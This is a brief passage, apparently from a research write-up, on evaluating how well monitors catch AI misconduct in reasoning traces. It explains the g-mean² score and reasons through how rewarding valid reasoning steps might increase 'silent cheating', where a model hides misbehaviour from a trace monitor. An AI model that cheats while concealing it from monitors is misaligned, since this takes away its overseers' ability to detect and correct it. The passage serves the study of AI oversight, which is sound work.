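Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) made a broader measure available in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, which released most of OpenAI's monitorability datasets and the code for its score, g-mean². This is the square of the geometric mean that Hase and Potts used, so a monitor that catches 80% of misconduct and clears 90% of innocent cases scores 0.8 × 0.9, or 0.72.

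If strict validity increased silent cheating and tolerant validity didn't, the problem would be how the judge treats admissions, and a better rubric could fix it. If both increased it about as much as the reward for short sentences did, almost any pressure on the trace would be harmful, and developers who rely on monitoring should keep step scores out of training. If neither increased it, developers could reward valid steps and still monitor the traces, at least with that amount of training.
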